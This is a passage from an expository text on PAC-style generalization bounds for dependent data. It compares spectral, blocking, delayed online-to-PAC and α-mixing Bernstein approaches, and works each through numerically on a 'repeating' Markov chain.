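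That judgement holds for a fixed number of steps. *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler* (Owen, 2015) instead fixes the total computing time. Advancing the chain takes one unit of time and evaluating the quantity of interest takes θ, so a thinned chain can run for more steps. With autocorrelation 0.9^k at lag k, thinning improves efficiency once θ exceeds about 0.006, although the gain is negligible at that point. At θ = 1, keeping every eighth point is best and makes the estimate 1.68 times as efficient as it would be without thinning. At θ = 10, keeping every seventeenth point is best and makes it 5.53 times as efficient. This ratio can never exceed 1 + θ.

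Thinning can matter a lot when labels are expensive, as they often are. Suppose we have 10,000 unlabelled rows from the autoregression with a = 0.9 and can afford to label 1,000. Labelling the first 1,000 rows gives an n_eff of about 53 and an ε of 0.27. Labelling every tenth row instead gives an n_eff of 483 and an ε of 0.089, which is nearly as good as labelling all 10,000.

### Dropping the repeats

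On the repeating chain, a learner can do better by keeping one copy of each distinct example than by using the full data or any thinned version of it. About 1,000 examples remain, and they are independent draws from π. Their number is random but independent of which examples the chain drew, so the bound for independent data applies with the number that remain. For 1,000 examples, ε is about 0.062. The number varies by chance from roughly 940 to 1,060, which changes ε only from 0.064 to 0.060.

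When each distinct example is weighted by its run length, Hoeffding's inequality for a weighted average of independent losses gives an effective sample size of about 526, the same as the variance calculation, because the run lengths are unequal. Weighting the examples equally raises this to 1,000, the number of distinct examples. The effective sample size of the same 10,000 rows therefore depends on the estimator as well as the data.

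Removing repeats is safe here only because every example has the same chance of being repeated. Suppose fresh draws fall equally often into two groups, but runs average ten rows in the first group and two in the second. The first group then makes up 83% of the rows but only 50% of the distinct examples. A predictor that is wrong on every example in the first group and right on every example in the second has a true error of 0.83 under the stationary distribution, but its error on the list without repeats would be near 0.5. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm also stays longer in some states than in others, so the repeats in its output must be kept.

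### What no learner can beat

No learner can avoid losing some sample size on the repeating chain. Each label repeats along with its input, so the data consist of a list of distinct examples and a list of run lengths. The run lengths depend only on λ, so anyone with just the distinct examples could generate run lengths at random and produce a data set with the same distribution as the original. Any learner that succeeds with the 10,000 rows could therefore succeed with the distinct examples alone, of which there are about n(1 − λ), or 1,000.

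In a simple example, the labels are tosses of a slightly biased coin, and a learner chooses between always predicting 0 and always predicting 1. With 10,000 independent examples, the best rule picks the better predictor 95% of the time if their true errors differ by 0.016. With the 1,000 distinct examples of the repeating chain, the errors must differ by 0.052 for the same success rate. A majority vote over all 10,000 rows needs a difference of 0.072, because it gives long runs too much weight.

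A theorem that assumes only λ = 0.9 therefore cannot guarantee more than about 1,000 effective examples for every chain. The spectral bound guarantees 526, so a better bound could increase n_eff by a factor of at most 1.9, which would reduce ε by a factor of at most 1.4. The limit of 1,000 need not hold for chains with more structure. For example, if the inputs repeat but each row's label has fresh noise, the repeated rows add information, which matters for least-squares regression.

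A user who treats the rows as independent will report an ε of 0.0195 instead of the 0.085 that is valid for the chain, making the bound about 4.4 times too tight. Suppose all 100 predictors are useless, each wrong on a random half of all examples independently of the others. On the repeating chain, the lowest of the 100 measured errors is typically about 0.445. The bound for independent data then puts the chosen predictor's true error at no more than 0.465, which is better than guessing, although its true error is 0.5. The corrected bound is 0.53, which is above the true error.

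## Large hypothesis classes: cutting the series into blocks

The spectral bound covers only a finite list of predictors on a Markov chain. Most learning methods choose from infinite families, such as all linear classifiers, and many series are not Markov chains. The standard way to handle both problems is to cut the series into blocks, keep only those far enough apart to be almost independent, and apply the theory for independent data to them. Bernstein (1927), in *Sur l'extension du théorème limite du calcul des probabilités*, used this idea to extend the central limit theorem to sums of dependent quantities. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, applied it to whole classes of functions at once, and most PAC bounds for dependent data still rely on it.

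### Replacing the blocks with independent copies

Let n = 2aµ, and cut the series into 2µ consecutive blocks of a rows each. The odd-numbered blocks then have gaps of a rows between them, which the even-numbered blocks fill. Now imagine µ independent blocks, each with the same distribution as a real odd-numbered block. Inside a block the rows keep all their dependence, but no block tells us anything about another. For any event that depends only on the odd-numbered blocks, Yu's lemma states that

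| P(event for the real blocks) − P(event for the independent blocks) | ≤ (µ − 1) β(a).

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, write out the full proof, which replaces one block at a time, starting with the last. By the definition of β, the average total variation distance between the last block's distribution given all the earlier blocks and its unconditional distribution is at most β(a). Replacing the last block with an independent copy therefore changes the probability of any event by at most β(a). The same step works for each earlier block except the first, which needs no replacement, so there are µ − 1 steps in total.

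In the repeating chain, this penalty comes from the chance that the chain repeats one example across the whole gap between two neighbouring odd-numbered blocks. The two blocks are independent if the chain makes at least one fresh draw between them. With a = 81, the probability that it makes none is below 0.9^81, or about 0.0002. With 61 blocks there are 60 gaps, so the probability that this happens in any of them is below 0.012.

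Yu's constant is right for any quantity that is never negative, and the learning bounds below use the lemma only for probabilities. Kuznetsov and Mohri noticed that the constant is too small for quantities that can take both signs. For example, if two fair coin tosses score 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, the average score is 1 when the second toss is a copy of the first and 0 when the tosses are independent. Here β is 1/2, so the change in the average is twice what Yu's constant allows.

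Berbee's lemma, a closely related result, pairs the independent blocks with the real ones so that the two blocks in each pair differ only with probability β(a). *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) uses this version to extend error bounds for neural networks to time series, with an added term of nβ(a)/(2a), which is µβ(a). Neither version works with α(k), which limits the dependence between single pairs of events but not the distance between whole distributions, so bounds under α-mixing need a different argument.

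### A bound for infinite classes

With independent blocks in hand, we still need a substitute for |H|, which is infinite. Rademacher complexity measures the size of a class by how well it can fit pure noise. Take µ independent examples z_1, …, z_µ and toss a fair coin for each, giving it a sign σ_i of +1 or −1. Then find the predictor whose losses best match the signs, with high losses where the sign is positive and low ones where it is negative. The complexity is the average success of this search over examples and coin tosses:

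Rad_µ(H) = (2/µ) E[ max over h of Σ σ_i ℓ(h, z_i) ],

where ℓ(h, z) is the loss of h on example z. For a single predictor it is 0, because the signs cancel on average. For a class that can produce every pattern of zero and one losses, it is 1, and no guarantee is possible. Threshold rules, which predict 1 when a number exceeds some cutoff, are an infinite class between these extremes. On 61 examples they can produce at most 62 different patterns, so for this purpose they are no richer than a list of 62 predictors.

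Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, proved the following. Let the series be stationary, let the losses lie between 0 and M, and let δ be larger than 2(µ − 1)β(a). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + Rad_µ(H) + M sqrt( ln(2/δ′) / (2µ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(µ − 1)β(a).

(Their definition of the complexity puts an absolute value around the sum, which the proof does not need.) This is the bound for µ independent examples, with part of the allowed failure probability reserved for replacing the blocks with independent ones.

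The proof bounds the largest value of R(h) − r(h) over the class, which covers every predictor at once. The measured error r(h) is the average of the errors on the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks, so if the largest gap over the full series exceeds ε, the largest gap on at least one half also exceeds ε. Because the series is stationary, this is equally likely for both halves, and the probability for the full series is at most twice that for the odd-numbered half. Replacing the odd-numbered blocks with independent ones adds at most 2(µ − 1)β(a) to this bound.

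McDiarmid's inequality then applies to the independent blocks. By this inequality, a function of many independent inputs is unlikely to be far from its mean if no single input can change it much. Each block has weight 1/µ in the measured error, so changing one block moves the largest gap by at most M/µ. Hence the largest gap exceeds its mean by more than s with probability at most exp(−2µs²/M²).

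We still have to bound the mean of the largest gap. To do this, we draw a second set of µ independent blocks. The true error of a predictor is its expected measured error on this second set, so the mean of the largest gap is at most the mean of the largest difference between the measured errors on the two sets. Each block in the first set has the same distribution as its counterpart in the second, so we can toss a coin to decide whether to swap them without changing this mean. The coin tosses give the signs σ_i, but here the signs multiply block averages instead of single losses. A block average is an average over the a positions in the block, and the rows in any one position, such as the third row of every block, are µ independent examples. Since the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima, the mean of the largest gap is at most Rad_µ(H). Setting 2 exp(−2µs²/M²) + 2(µ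 − 1)β(a) equal to δ and solving for s gives the theorem.

A learner who does not know π can't calculate Rad_µ(H), so Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a second version that uses the complexity measured on µ actual rows, one from each odd-numbered block. The final term becomes 3M sqrt( ln(4/δ′)/(2µ) ), and the amount subtracted from δ for treating the blocks as independent doubles. Both versions assume β(a) is known, but in practice it usually has to be estimated from the data.

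### How the mixing rate sets the block length

Longer blocks mean wider gaps and so a smaller β(a), but they also mean fewer blocks. Suppose we allow half of δ for the replacement. Since µ = n/(2a), it is enough that

(n/a) β(a) ≤ δ/2.

If β(k) ≤ C exp(−ck), this requires a ≥ (1/c) ln( 2Cn/(aδ) ). For large n, the block length must grow like (ln n)/c, and the number of blocks is about cn/(2 ln n). The logarithm appears because a longer series has more gaps, and every gap must be long enough to make the blocks on either side nearly independent. *Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* (2026) uses essentially the same block length, (1/c) ln(n/δ), and obtains an effective sample size of order n/ln(n/δ).

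Many series forget more slowly. If β(k) ≤ Bk^(−r), the condition becomes a^(1+r) ≥ 2Bn/δ. The block length then grows like n^(1/(1+r)), and

µ is of order n^(r/(1+r)).

The loss is now a power of n. For r = 1, the number of blocks grows only like √n, so doubling the number of blocks takes four times as much data, and ε shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, a million rows give about 1,460 blocks for r = 2 but only 79 for r = 1. The repeating chain, whose dependence decays exponentially, gives 4,132 blocks.

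Part of this loss comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Yu's result for classes of finite VC dimension has an error of order n^(−s/(1+s)) when β(k) decays slightly faster than k^(−s), which is twice the exponent above. *Reading Group* (Katsouris, 2022), a set of lecture slides on Yu's paper, gives the same block length as here, n^(1/(1+s)), and restricts the mixing exponent to at most 1. The error is smaller because an average over a long block varies less than a single row. For s below 1, its variance falls like a^(−s), so the average over µ blocks has a variance of order a^(−s)/µ. With a = n^(1/(1+s)), the square root of this is n^(−s/(1+s)).

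Mohri and Rostamizadeh's rate for kernel classifiers, which separate classes by similarity to the training examples, is slower than the simple calculation gives. At r = 2, their complexity term shrinks only like n^(−1/8), and for r ≤ 1 the bound does not converge. They use a sum over all n rows as an upper limit on the complexity of µ examples, and remark that a better estimate of this sum would improve the bound.

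### The repeating chain in 61 blocks

For 100 predictors, the union bound works better than Rademacher complexity. The standard estimate for a finite class, Massart's lemma, puts the complexity alone at about 0.8 when µ = 61. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the independent block averages instead gives

ε = sqrt( ln(2|H|/δ′) / (2µ) ), with the same δ′ as before.

The factor of 2 comes from the two halves. The replacement error is added only once, not 100 times, because the lemma covers the single event that at least one predictor violates its bound. The results for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 depend on the block length as follows.

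| Block length a | Blocks µ | Replacement cost 2(µ − 1)β(a) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 67 | 0.054 | no guarantee |
| 75 | 66 | 0.048 | 0.30 |
| 81 | 61 | 0.024 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.003 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 25 | below 0.001 | 0.41 |

At a = 74, the replacement term exceeds δ and the theorem gives no bound. Slightly longer blocks bring the term below δ, and around a = 81 the exact choice hardly matters. At a = 81, the 61 pairs of blocks use 9,882 rows, so the learner drops the last 118. An ε of 0.27 corresponds to about 52 independent examples under the formula for independent data. The spectral bound gave an ε of 0.085 and 526 independent examples for the same chain.

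Two steps in the proof account for nearly all of this tenfold loss. First, the proof splits the data into halves and needs each half to be accurate by itself, so it gains nothing from averaging them. Second, it counts a whole block as one example. A block of 81 rows contains nine distinct examples on average, and by the variance formula its mean loss is as accurate as the mean of 4.8 independent losses. But Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities use only the fact that the block's mean loss lies between 0 and 1. Correcting for both steps by multiplying 61 by 2 and by 4.8 gives roughly 590, close to the spectral count. This is slightly too high because neighbouring blocks are not quite independent.

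Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and so recovers some of the second loss, which is why *Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* applies it to the odd-numbered blocks. On the repeating chain, Bernstein's inequality with the exact variance of a block mean lowers ε from 0.27 to about 0.18.

Kuznetsov and Mohri replace blocks with single rows spaced *a* apart. This splits the series into *a* interleaved subsequences of *n/a* rows each, without using any rows as gaps. On the repeating chain, each subsequence has 81 rows, compared with 61 blocks before. But the bound must now cover 123 subsequences instead of two halves, which increases the logarithm, and ε is 0.28.

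More data does not close the gap between the block bound and the spectral bound. With a million rows of the repeating chain, the blocks must be 121 rows long, so we can count one block for every 242 rows, compared with one for every 164 before. The spectral bound gives one effective example for every 19 rows at any n. For 100 predictors and a million rows, ε is 0.033 with the block bound and 0.0085 with the spectral bound.

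### What the weaker bound covers

The block bound has the advantage of applying to infinite classes. With the same million rows, Massart's lemma and the theorem of Mohri and Rostamizadeh give an ε of about 0.15 that holds for all threshold rules simultaneously.

The proof also works without the Markov property, since it needs only stationarity and a β(k) that decays. It can therefore apply to readings from a machine whose internal state nobody records, where the latest reading alone does not determine the distribution of the next. It also covers the Gaussian autoregression, whose β(k) falls exponentially although its mixing time is infinite.

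Barrera and Gobet (2021), in *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples*, also drop the assumption of stationarity. One of their applications is estimating financial risk in rare events, where independent sampling is too slow and analysts instead simulate a Markov chain whose starting distribution is not π. For squared loss they obtain an error of order (log n)/n, compared with about 1/√n from an argument based on McDiarmid's inequality.

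If a forecast uses the last q values of a series, each example overlaps with its neighbours, and a gap of a rows is effectively a gap of only a − q. The theorem bounds the error on a new example drawn from π independently of the training data. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, a 2008 paper also by Mohri and Rostamizadeh, points out that earlier studies all used this definition of error, even for time series, where the natural test is the next observation. The two errors differ greatly in the repeating chain, where the next row repeats the last training example with probability 0.9. A learner that only memorises that example will usually predict the next row correctly, whatever its error under π.

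Kuznetsov and Mohri argue that mixing is necessary for learning in this averaged sense. For any learning algorithm, they construct a process that draws one of two examples at the start and repeats it forever. At some sample sizes, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/8 of an error 0.5 above the best possible. This proves that no algorithm succeeds on every stationary process, but some processes can be learned without mixing. The chain that cycles through three states, for example, does not mix, but three rows contain everything there is to learn about it.

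### Markets that switch between calm and crisis

When a simple Markov chain drives the dependence, one can write the block length directly in terms of its transition probabilities. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, does this for data that alternate between a calm regime and a crisis regime. Let p be the daily probability of entering a crisis and q that of leaving one, with p + q at most 1. The spectral gap of the regime chain is g = p + q. If C is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime, then β(k) ≤ C(1 − g)^k. A block length of

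b = ln(nC)/g, rounded up,

makes β(b) at most 1/n, and Poudel takes the number of blocks as the effective sample size:

n_eff = n/b, rounded down, which is at least ng / ( ln(nC) + 2 ).

Suppose that p = 0.01 and q = 0.04, so that a fifth of all days are crisis days. Then g = 0.05 and C = 5. Eight years of trading, or about 2,000 days, must be divided into blocks of 185 days, so n_eff is 10. This is still too high, because Poudel counts adjacent blocks with no gaps between them. Yu's argument requires the gaps, which leaves five blocks.

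For a finite class, the spectral bound gives a much larger effective sample size. If the days' data are independent given the regimes, the regime and the day's data together form a reversible Markov chain with second-largest eigenvalue 0.95, and n_eff is 2,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 51. Real prices also depend on each other within a regime, and neither count includes this dependence.

A larger n_eff would not protect a forecaster from a change in the mix of regimes. Poudel's bound therefore adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the share of crisis days in training and the probability of a crisis on the next day. Poudel tested the penalty on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, training on eight years and testing on the following two. When Poudel calculated the penalty from the actual share of crisis days in the test period, it had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of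 the change in error. Much of this correlation is built in, because Poudel calculates the change in error as the difference in crisis shares times a second factor, and the penalty contains the same difference. When Poudel estimated the penalty from training data alone, as a forecaster would have to, the correlation was 0.084, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Delayed feedback instead of independent copies

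*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) does not use independent copies. The proof uses a game in which an online learner, one that updates as data arrive, chooses a probability distribution over predictors in each round t. The learner's penalty is the average loss of those predictors on row t minus their true error. Feedback is delayed, so the choice in round t can depend only on rows up to t − d. The game is only a device for the proof and never has to be played.

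Suppose we want a guarantee for the output of some ordinary learning algorithm. Its true error minus its measured error is, by definition, minus its average cost over the n rounds. Adding and subtracting the online learner's average cost splits this into two parts:

true error − measured error = regret/n − (average cost of the online learner).

The regret is the online learner's total cost minus that of the algorithm's output. Standard theorems limit it for any sequence of data, dependent or not. The second part is small because the online learner made each choice without the d most recent rows. Let e(d) be the most by which a predictor's expected loss on a row can fall below its true error, given everything that happened at least d steps earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, every learning algorithm then satisfies

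true error − measured error ≤ regret/n + e(d) + sqrt( 2d ln(1/δ) / n ).

For the usual online methods, regret/n is of order sqrt(d/n), so the bound behaves as if there were n/d examples. If the online learner uses exponential weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the algorithm's output has moved from a distribution fixed in advance, replaces the size of the class in the bound, so the class can be infinite.

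The block argument adds β(a) to the failure probability once for every gap. Here the dependence adds e(d) to the error only once, so the spacing can be shorter. If e(d) decays like d^(−r), the best delay balances d^(−r) against sqrt(d/n) and is of order n^(1/(1+2r)). The effective sample size is then of order n^(2r/(1+2r)), compared with n^(r/(1+r)) for the simple block bound. For r = 1, these are n^(2/3) and n^(1/2). With exponential decay, the delay is proportional to ln n and the two methods have the same rate. The proof still uses part of the block technique, splitting the rounds into d interleaved sequences to bound both the regret and the online learner's loss.

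The repeating chain has e(d) = 0.9^d. With 100 predictors and exponential weights, the best delay is 29 and ε is about 0.34, worse than the 0.27 from blocks. The reason is loose constants. For a fixed list of predictors, we can skip the game and apply the same reasoning to each one separately, using Hoeffding's inequality on the interleaved sequences and then the union bound. This gives

ε = 0.9^d + sqrt( d ln(|H|/δ) / (2n) ),

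which is about 0.14 at d = 40. That corresponds to 199 independent examples, nearly four times as many as with blocks but still well short of the spectral bound's 526.

Abélès and colleagues also cover predictors that use the entire past of a series, provided the influence of old observations fades. Kuznetsov and Mohri had listed bounds for models with unlimited memory as an open problem.

Their condition on the data is weaker than β-mixing in that it concerns only the predictors' expected losses, not the whole distribution of the data. But it must hold after every possible past, while β(k) averages over pasts. In the Gaussian autoregression, a predictor that errs exactly when the value is above the series mean has a true error of 0.5, yet for any d, its expected loss stays near zero for d steps after a low enough value. So e(d) is 0.5 for every d, and the delayed game gives no useful bound,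 while the block argument still works.

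## A stricter count under strong mixing

The block argument needs a decaying β(k). A different line of work assumes only that α(k) decays, and there "effective number of observations" became a technical term. Zou, Li and Xu (2009), in *The generalization performance of ERM algorithm with strongly mixing observations*, trace it to an inequality that Modha and Masry proved in 1996. It extends Bernstein's inequality to processes with

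α(k) ≤ c exp(−b k^γ)

for some b > 0, γ > 0 and c ≥ 0. For a stationary process of this kind and one fixed predictor h, whose loss lies between 0 and 1 and has variance at most σ²,

P( R(h) − r(h) ≥ s ) ≤ (1 + 4e^(−2) c) exp( −3 n_eff s² / (6σ² + 2s) ).

The effective sample size n_eff is n divided by (8n/b)^(1/(γ+1)), with the divisor rounded up to a whole number and the result rounded down. Replacing n_eff with n in the bound and dropping the factor in front gives Bernstein's inequality for independent data.

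### Where the exponent comes from

Let k be the rounded-up number. Taking every k-th row splits the series into k interleaved subsequences of about m = n/k rows each. Hang, Feng and colleagues (2016) call this jump selection in *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes*. The average over all rows is an average of the subsequence averages, and the exponential function is convex, so it is enough to bound the exponential moment of a single subsequence's average.

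As with independent data, we want to replace the mean of a product by the product of the means. Strong mixing allows this at a price. If X depends on the past and Y on what happens at least k steps later, then

| E[XY] − E[X] E[Y] | ≤ 4 α(k) × max|X| × max|Y|.

Here X and Y are products of exponentials. Each factor in Bernstein's argument can be as large as e³, so a product over m rows can reach e^(3m), even though its mean is usually far smaller. The total error from splitting the product is therefore at most about 4mα(k)e^(3m), and α(k) has to be small enough to cancel the exponential. Choosing k so that b k^γ ≥ 8m is sufficient, and the error that remains is the term 4e^(−2)c in front of the bound. Since m is about n/k, the condition becomes k^(γ+1) ≥ 8n/b, which leaves

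n_eff of order n^(γ/(γ+1)).

The block argument avoids this cost because it compares probabilities, which never exceed 1, so gaps of order ln n are long enough.

### Eleven examples out of 10,000

The repeating chain has α(k) = 0.25 × 0.9^k, so c = 0.25, b = 0.105 and γ = 1. Then (8n/b)^(1/2) is 872.9, which rounds up to 873, and 10,000/873 rounds down to 11. With 100 predictors, δ = 0.05 and the largest possible variance of 1/4, the inequality and a union bound give ε of about 0.87. This is close to useless, since an estimate of a loss between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1. In the formula for independent data, an ε of 0.87 corresponds to just five examples. The difference between 5 and 11 comes from Bernstein's inequality, which is weaker than Hoeffding's for a sample this small and a variance this large.

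The spacing of 873 rows is far larger than this chain needs. The probability that it makes no fresh draw in 873 steps is about 10^(−40). The block argument required gaps of only 81 rows for the same chain.

With γ = 1 the effective count grows only like √n, so a million rows give 114 effective examples and an ε of 0.21, compared with 0.033 from the block method and 0.0085 from the spectral bound. Reaching the 526 effective examples that the spectral bound gives for 10,000 rows would take about 21 million rows. The block method's count grows as slowly as √n only when β(k) decays like 1/k, but for the repeating chain β(k) decays exponentially.

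### The oracle inequality for a finite class

An oracle inequality compares a learner's error with the error it could have achieved by knowing the best predictor in advance. Steinwart and Christmann (2009), in *Fast Learning from Non-i.i.d. Observations*, proved one from Modha and Masry's inequality. Let ĥ be the predictor in a finite class H with the lowest measured error, and let R* be the lowest true error of any predictor, inside H or outside it. For losses between 0 and 1 and large enough n, with probability at least 1 − 3Ce^(−τ),

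R(ĥ) − R* < 3 min over h in H of (R(h) − R*) + ( 36 A V (τ + ln|H|) / N )^(1/(2−ϑ)) + 4Aτ/(3N),

where N = n^(γ/(γ+1)), A = (8^(2+γ)/b)^(1/(1+γ)) and C = 1 + 4e^(−2)c.

The constants V and ϑ bound the mean squared difference between the loss of h and the loss of the best possible predictor, which must be at most V(R(h) − R*)^ϑ for every h in H. This always holds with ϑ = 0 and V = 1. For squared loss with bounded labels it holds with ϑ = 1, because a nearly optimal predictor has nearly the same loss as the best one on most examples. With ϑ = 1, the middle term shrinks like 1/N, instead of 1/√N with ϑ = 0. When γ = 1, these rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4), with exponents half those for independent data.

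The dependence of the data enters the proof only through the Bernstein inequality, which bounds the fluctuation of each predictor's excess loss. The proof then takes a union bound over H and solves for the excess error of ĥ. If we use the Bernstein inequality for independent data instead, the same steps give the same result with N = n, A = 2 and C = 1. Up to constants, this is the standard oracle inequality for independent examples.

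The constants matter a lot at realistic sample sizes. In the repeating chain, N is 100 but A is about 70, and the middle term with ϑ = 0 drops below 1 only after roughly 490 million rows. Part of the reason so many rows are needed is that a simple power of n replaces the rounded count, which cuts the 11 effective examples to fewer than 3. The factor of 3 in front of the first term also remains however much data there is, so if the best predictor in H is 0.1 worse than R*, the inequality can never guarantee an excess error below 0.3.

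It is more useful for showing how to carry results over from independent data. Zou and colleagues used the count for infinite classes that a finite number of small balls can cover. Steinwart and Christmann applied it to least-squares support vector machines, which fit smooth functions by penalising complexity. The best penalty depends on γ, which is seldom known, but they point out that a learner can fit with many penalties on the first half of the series, choose among them on the second half, and keep the same rate. *Robust deep learning from weakly dependent data* (2024) still states its error bound for neural networks in terms of Modha and Masry's count. In *A general framework for deep learning*, Kengne and Wade (2025) assume a general Bernstein-type inequality, so one proof covers independent data and several kinds of mixing.

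### An inequality that loses only logarithms

Steinwart and Christmann wrote that they did not know whether the inequality they used was optimal, and that a better one would improve their results at once. Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio (2009), in *Bernstein inequality and moderate deviations under strong mixing conditions*, published such an inequality in the same year. They assume that α(k) ≤ exp(−2ck) for some c > 0, which is the case γ = 1, and that the variables are bounded. The process need not be stationary or Markov. In the notation used here, for a stationary process and n ≥ 2,

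P( R(h) − r(h) ≥ s ) ≤ exp( −K n s² / ( v² + 1/n + s (ln n)² ) ),

where K depends only on c, and v² is the variance of the loss plus twice the sum of the absolute autocovariances at all lags. A second version, for n ≥ 4, has the denominator 1 + s (ln n)(ln ln n). Its logarithmic term is smaller, but it ignores the variance.

For a fixed deviation s, the exponent is of order n/(ln n)², which is the effective number that Hang and colleagues assign to such processes. In a guarantee for a finite list of predictors, s shrinks like 1/√n, so s(ln n)² tends to zero and the exponent approaches Kns²/v². The effective sample size is then eventually proportional to n, which is better still. The assumption on α(k) is the same as before, so the √n came from the earlier proof rather than from the processes.

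The improvement comes from using gaps of different lengths. Jump selection puts the same long gap between all the rows it keeps. Merlevède and colleagues instead remove a stretch from the middle of the series, then a shorter one from the middle of each remaining half, and so on, as in the construction of the Cantor set. With 10,000 rows, the first gap has about 376 rows and the next two about 181 each. A long gap is necessary only between two long stretches, whose exponentials can be very large. Most gaps separate short stretches, so they can be short too. The splitting stops when the pieces are small enough to bound directly.

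The gaps take up at most half of the rows. The proof puts these removed rows together and repeats the procedure on them, then on the rows removed in that round, and so on. Each round bounds the expectation of exp(tS), where S is the sum of the centred losses, only when t is at most of order 1/ln n. Combining the rounds adds the reciprocals of these limits. About ln n rounds are needed to cover nearly all the rows, so the sum is of order (ln n)², which is the factor in the denominator. The second version stops after about ln ln n rounds and uses a cruder bound for the remaining rows.

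Merlevède and colleagues note that some correction of this sort is unavoidable for large deviations, because the classical results on large-deviation probabilities fail even for some φ-mixing chains with exponential decay. For Markov chains, they cite a 2008 inequality by Radosław Adamczak with ln n in place of (ln n)². Their companion paper, *A Bernstein type inequality and moderate deviations for weakly dependent sequences* (2009), covers slower mixing and unbounded variables. With bounded losses and γ = 1/2, for instance, it again gives an effective sample size proportional to n for small deviations, while Modha and Masry's count grows only like n^(1/3).

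Hang and colleagues collect the counts for different conditions, leaving out all constants:

| Condition | Effective number | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α(k) exponential, Modha and Masry | √n | 100 | 1,000 |
| α(k) exponential, Merlevède and colleagues | n/(ln n)² | 118 | 5,239 |
| α(k) exponential, Markov chain | n/ln n | 1,086 | 72,382 |
| φ-mixing, with a finite sum of √φ(k) | n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

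These numbers are growth rates and don't belong in the formula for independent data. For example, the φ-mixing inequality behind the last row has a constant of about 148 in the denominator of its exponent on the repeating chain. For 100 predictors and 10,000 rows, ε is 0.40, which is equivalent to 24 independent examples rather than 10,000.

Merlevède and colleagues do not give a value for K, but they do give the constants of a simpler inequality in the same paper. That inequality loses a factor of ln n even for small deviations. On the repeating chain with 100 predictors, it gives an ε below 1 only after about 1.3 million rows, when Modha and Masry's inequality already gives 0.19. With these constants, it is tighter than Modha and Masry's only beyond about 3.5 billion rows. A sharper proof could probably lower that figure, but for a data set of ordinary size, the better rate alone is not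 enough reason to choose the newer bound.

### What α-mixing covers

α-mixing is the weakest of the three conditions, so it covers the most processes. Under natural conditions, α(k) decays exponentially for autoregressive moving-average models and for GARCH models, which describe the changing volatility of financial prices.

The difference from β-mixing is easiest to see in high dimensions. Suppose a million sensors each record an independent Gaussian autoregression with a = 0.9, and each observation contains all the readings at one time. After 50 steps, each sensor's correlation with its earlier reading is only 0.005. No function of all the readings has a higher correlation with any function of the readings 50 steps earlier, so α(50) is at most 0.0013. But with a million weak correlations combined, it is almost always possible to tell whether two observations came from the same run, and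 β(50) is about 0.99. With infinitely many sensors, β(k) equals 1 at every lag and the block argument gives no useful bound, while α(k) is still at most 0.25 × 0.9^k. The spectral bound also covers this example, since the process is a reversible Markov chain with a gap of 0.1, but inequalities based on α(k) do not need the Markov property.

When β(k) does decay, the stronger condition makes it easier to handle rich classes of predictors. *Concentration inequalities for suprema of empirical processes with dependent data* (Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh, 2025) uses it to replace the data with independent copies. This gives the classical rate for nonlinear regression, with an effective sample size in place of the number of observations. The theorem does not fix that size, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing a block length.

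Some processes whose correlations decay quickly are not α-mixing. Let each value be half the previous value plus half the result of a coin toss, scored 0 or 1. Values k steps apart have a correlation of only 0.5^k, but the binary digits of the current value record every earlier toss. The current value therefore determines events in the distant past, and α(k) stays at 1/4. *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems* (Hang and Steinwart, 2015) handles such cases with coefficients that measure dependence only through sufficiently regular functions, such as those with bounded slope, which barely depend on distant digits. If these coefficients decay exponentially, the reduction in effective sample size is again only logarithmic, but the guarantee covers only predictors whose losses are regular in the same sense.

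*Concentration of weakly dependent Banach-valued sums and applications to statistical learning methods* (Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi, 2019) uses such coefficients to define the effective sample size as the largest number of evenly spaced rows whose remaining dependence is no bigger than the sampling error of that many independent rows. For the repeating chain this gives about 300 rows, but with the constants in the paper's inequality, ε is still about 0.65 for 100 predictors.

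## A bound that estimates the mixing rate from its own data

All the bounds so far require a number that describes how fast dependence in the process fades, such as λ or β(a). We know λ for the repeating chain, but not for a real series. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, objected that such bounds are "incalculable without knowledge of the rates", which nobody ever has. People usually assume a rate. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that assuming a gap of at least 0.1 gives an invalid bound if the true gap is 0.05, and a needlessly loose one if it is 0.9. They instead estimate the gap from the same series that the learner uses.

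### A gap for chains that are not reversible

Their bound uses the pseudo-spectral gap, γ_ps, which Daniel Paulin introduced in 2015. The eigenvalues of a non-reversible chain can be complex, and they say less about how fast it mixes. Paulin's remedy is to combine the chain P with its time reversal P*. Taking k steps backwards in time and then k steps forwards gives a reversible chain, (P*)^k P^k, which has an ordinary spectral gap. The pseudo-spectral gap is the best value per step:

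γ_ps = max over k ≥ 1 of (1/k) × gap of (P*)^k P^k.

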